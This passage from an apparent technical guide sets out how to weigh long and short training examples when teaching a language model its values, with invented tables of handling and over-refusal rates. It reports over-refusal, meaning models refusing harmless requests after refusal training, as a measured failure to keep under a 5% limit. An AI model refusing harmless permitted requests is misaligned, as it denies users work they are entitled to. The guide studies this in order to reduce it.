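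The first step goes against a finding in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, where using different questions for each mode separated the modes more cleanly. The goal there was to make the two modes behave differently, whereas a developer training values wants the same verdict in both. DuoAlign's results also favour comparing responses to the same request. The developer should still check that the short answers stay short.

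The fourth step measures the share in tokens because the difference from counting examples is large. Suppose a developer has 2,000 scenarios, counting the near-twins, with long answers of 1,500 tokens and short ones of 60. A total of 3 million tokens then divides as follows:

| Short share of tokens | Long examples | Short examples | Short share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
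| 10% | 1,800 | 5,000 | 74% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 25,000 | 96% |
| 100% | 0 | 50,000 | 100% |

A mix that is 10% short data by tokens is three quarters short data by number of examples. If the training code averages the loss over examples instead of tokens, the short answers will have three quarters of the weight. If each update uses a fixed number of examples, the last run will have 25 times as many updates as the first, so it is better to fill each batch to a set number of tokens.

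The last run also needs 25 short examples per scenario, which requires many wordings of each request and answer. A fifth run could use one long and one short example of every scenario. This would split the examples evenly, but short answers would make up only about 4% of the tokens.

### The procedure with invented numbers

The results below are invented. They assume 500 test cases for each score and a limit of 5% on over-refusal.

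| Short share of tokens | Long cases handled properly | Short cases handled properly | Worse score | Over-refusal, long | Over-refusal, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40% | 62% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 0% | 86% | 71% | 71% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 84% | 80% | 80% | 3% | 4% |
| 50% | 83% | 89% | 83% | 4% | 9% |
| 100% | 58% | 90% | 58% | 4% | 12% |

The even split ranks first when each mix is judged by the worse of its two scores. But it refuses 9% of the harmless short requests, which is over the limit, so the developer rejects it and takes the 10% mix.

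The first and last runs also give the two retained shares, which are (71 − 62) / (86 − 40), or about 0.20, from long to short and (58 − 40) / (90 − 62), or about 0.64, from short to long. In this example, short training carries over better than long training, but a model trained only on short data would be a poor choice because it mishandles 42% of the long cases. When choosing which model to release, the lower of each model's two scores is a more useful guide than the retained share.

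With 500 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between 80% and 83% could be due to chance. The over-refusal rate of 9% is more clearly above the limit. A sensible next step would be to add more harmless short requests to the even split and retest, or to test a share of 25%, with several random seeds for each.

Once the developer has settled the share of long and short examples, their order needs a separate test. The developer can train one copy of the model on shuffled data and another on long examples followed by the mixture, the order the Qwen team used for reasoning. Ending with short examples alone is riskier, because further training on unrelated chats eroded values in experiments by de la Fuente and Conmy.

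Some of these steps have better support than others:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Same scenarios in both versions | Some evidence, from DuoAlign's comparison of thinking modes. Nobody has tested it with long and short versions of a scenario. |
| Harmless near-twins | Good evidence that training on refusals can cause over-refusal. SIGMA used matched pairs but did not test them separately. |
| Varied prompts and tools | Evidence from Anthropic's altered chats, which changed both at once. |
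| Shares of 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% | Judgement. The OpenAI study shows only that 5% can have an effect. |
| Equal tokens | Judgement. Equal numbers of examples would be just as defensible. |
| Long examples before the mixture | Evidence from mathematics, none from values. |
| Choosing by the worse score | Judgement about what users are owed, since people will use the model in both contexts. |
| A limit on over-refusal | Good evidence that it is needed. The figure of 5% is a judgement. |

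The consistency penalty that Wang and colleagues used for restored prompts might also help here, by penalizing differences between a model's answers to the long and short versions of a scenario. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it could do harm if the model handles whichever version serves as the reference badly.

A developer who can do only two training runs should compare 0% and 10% short data. If the model trained only on long examples already handles short requests well, it needs no short data. If it doesn't, the second run shows whether a small amount fixes the problem and how much it hurts performance on long tasks.
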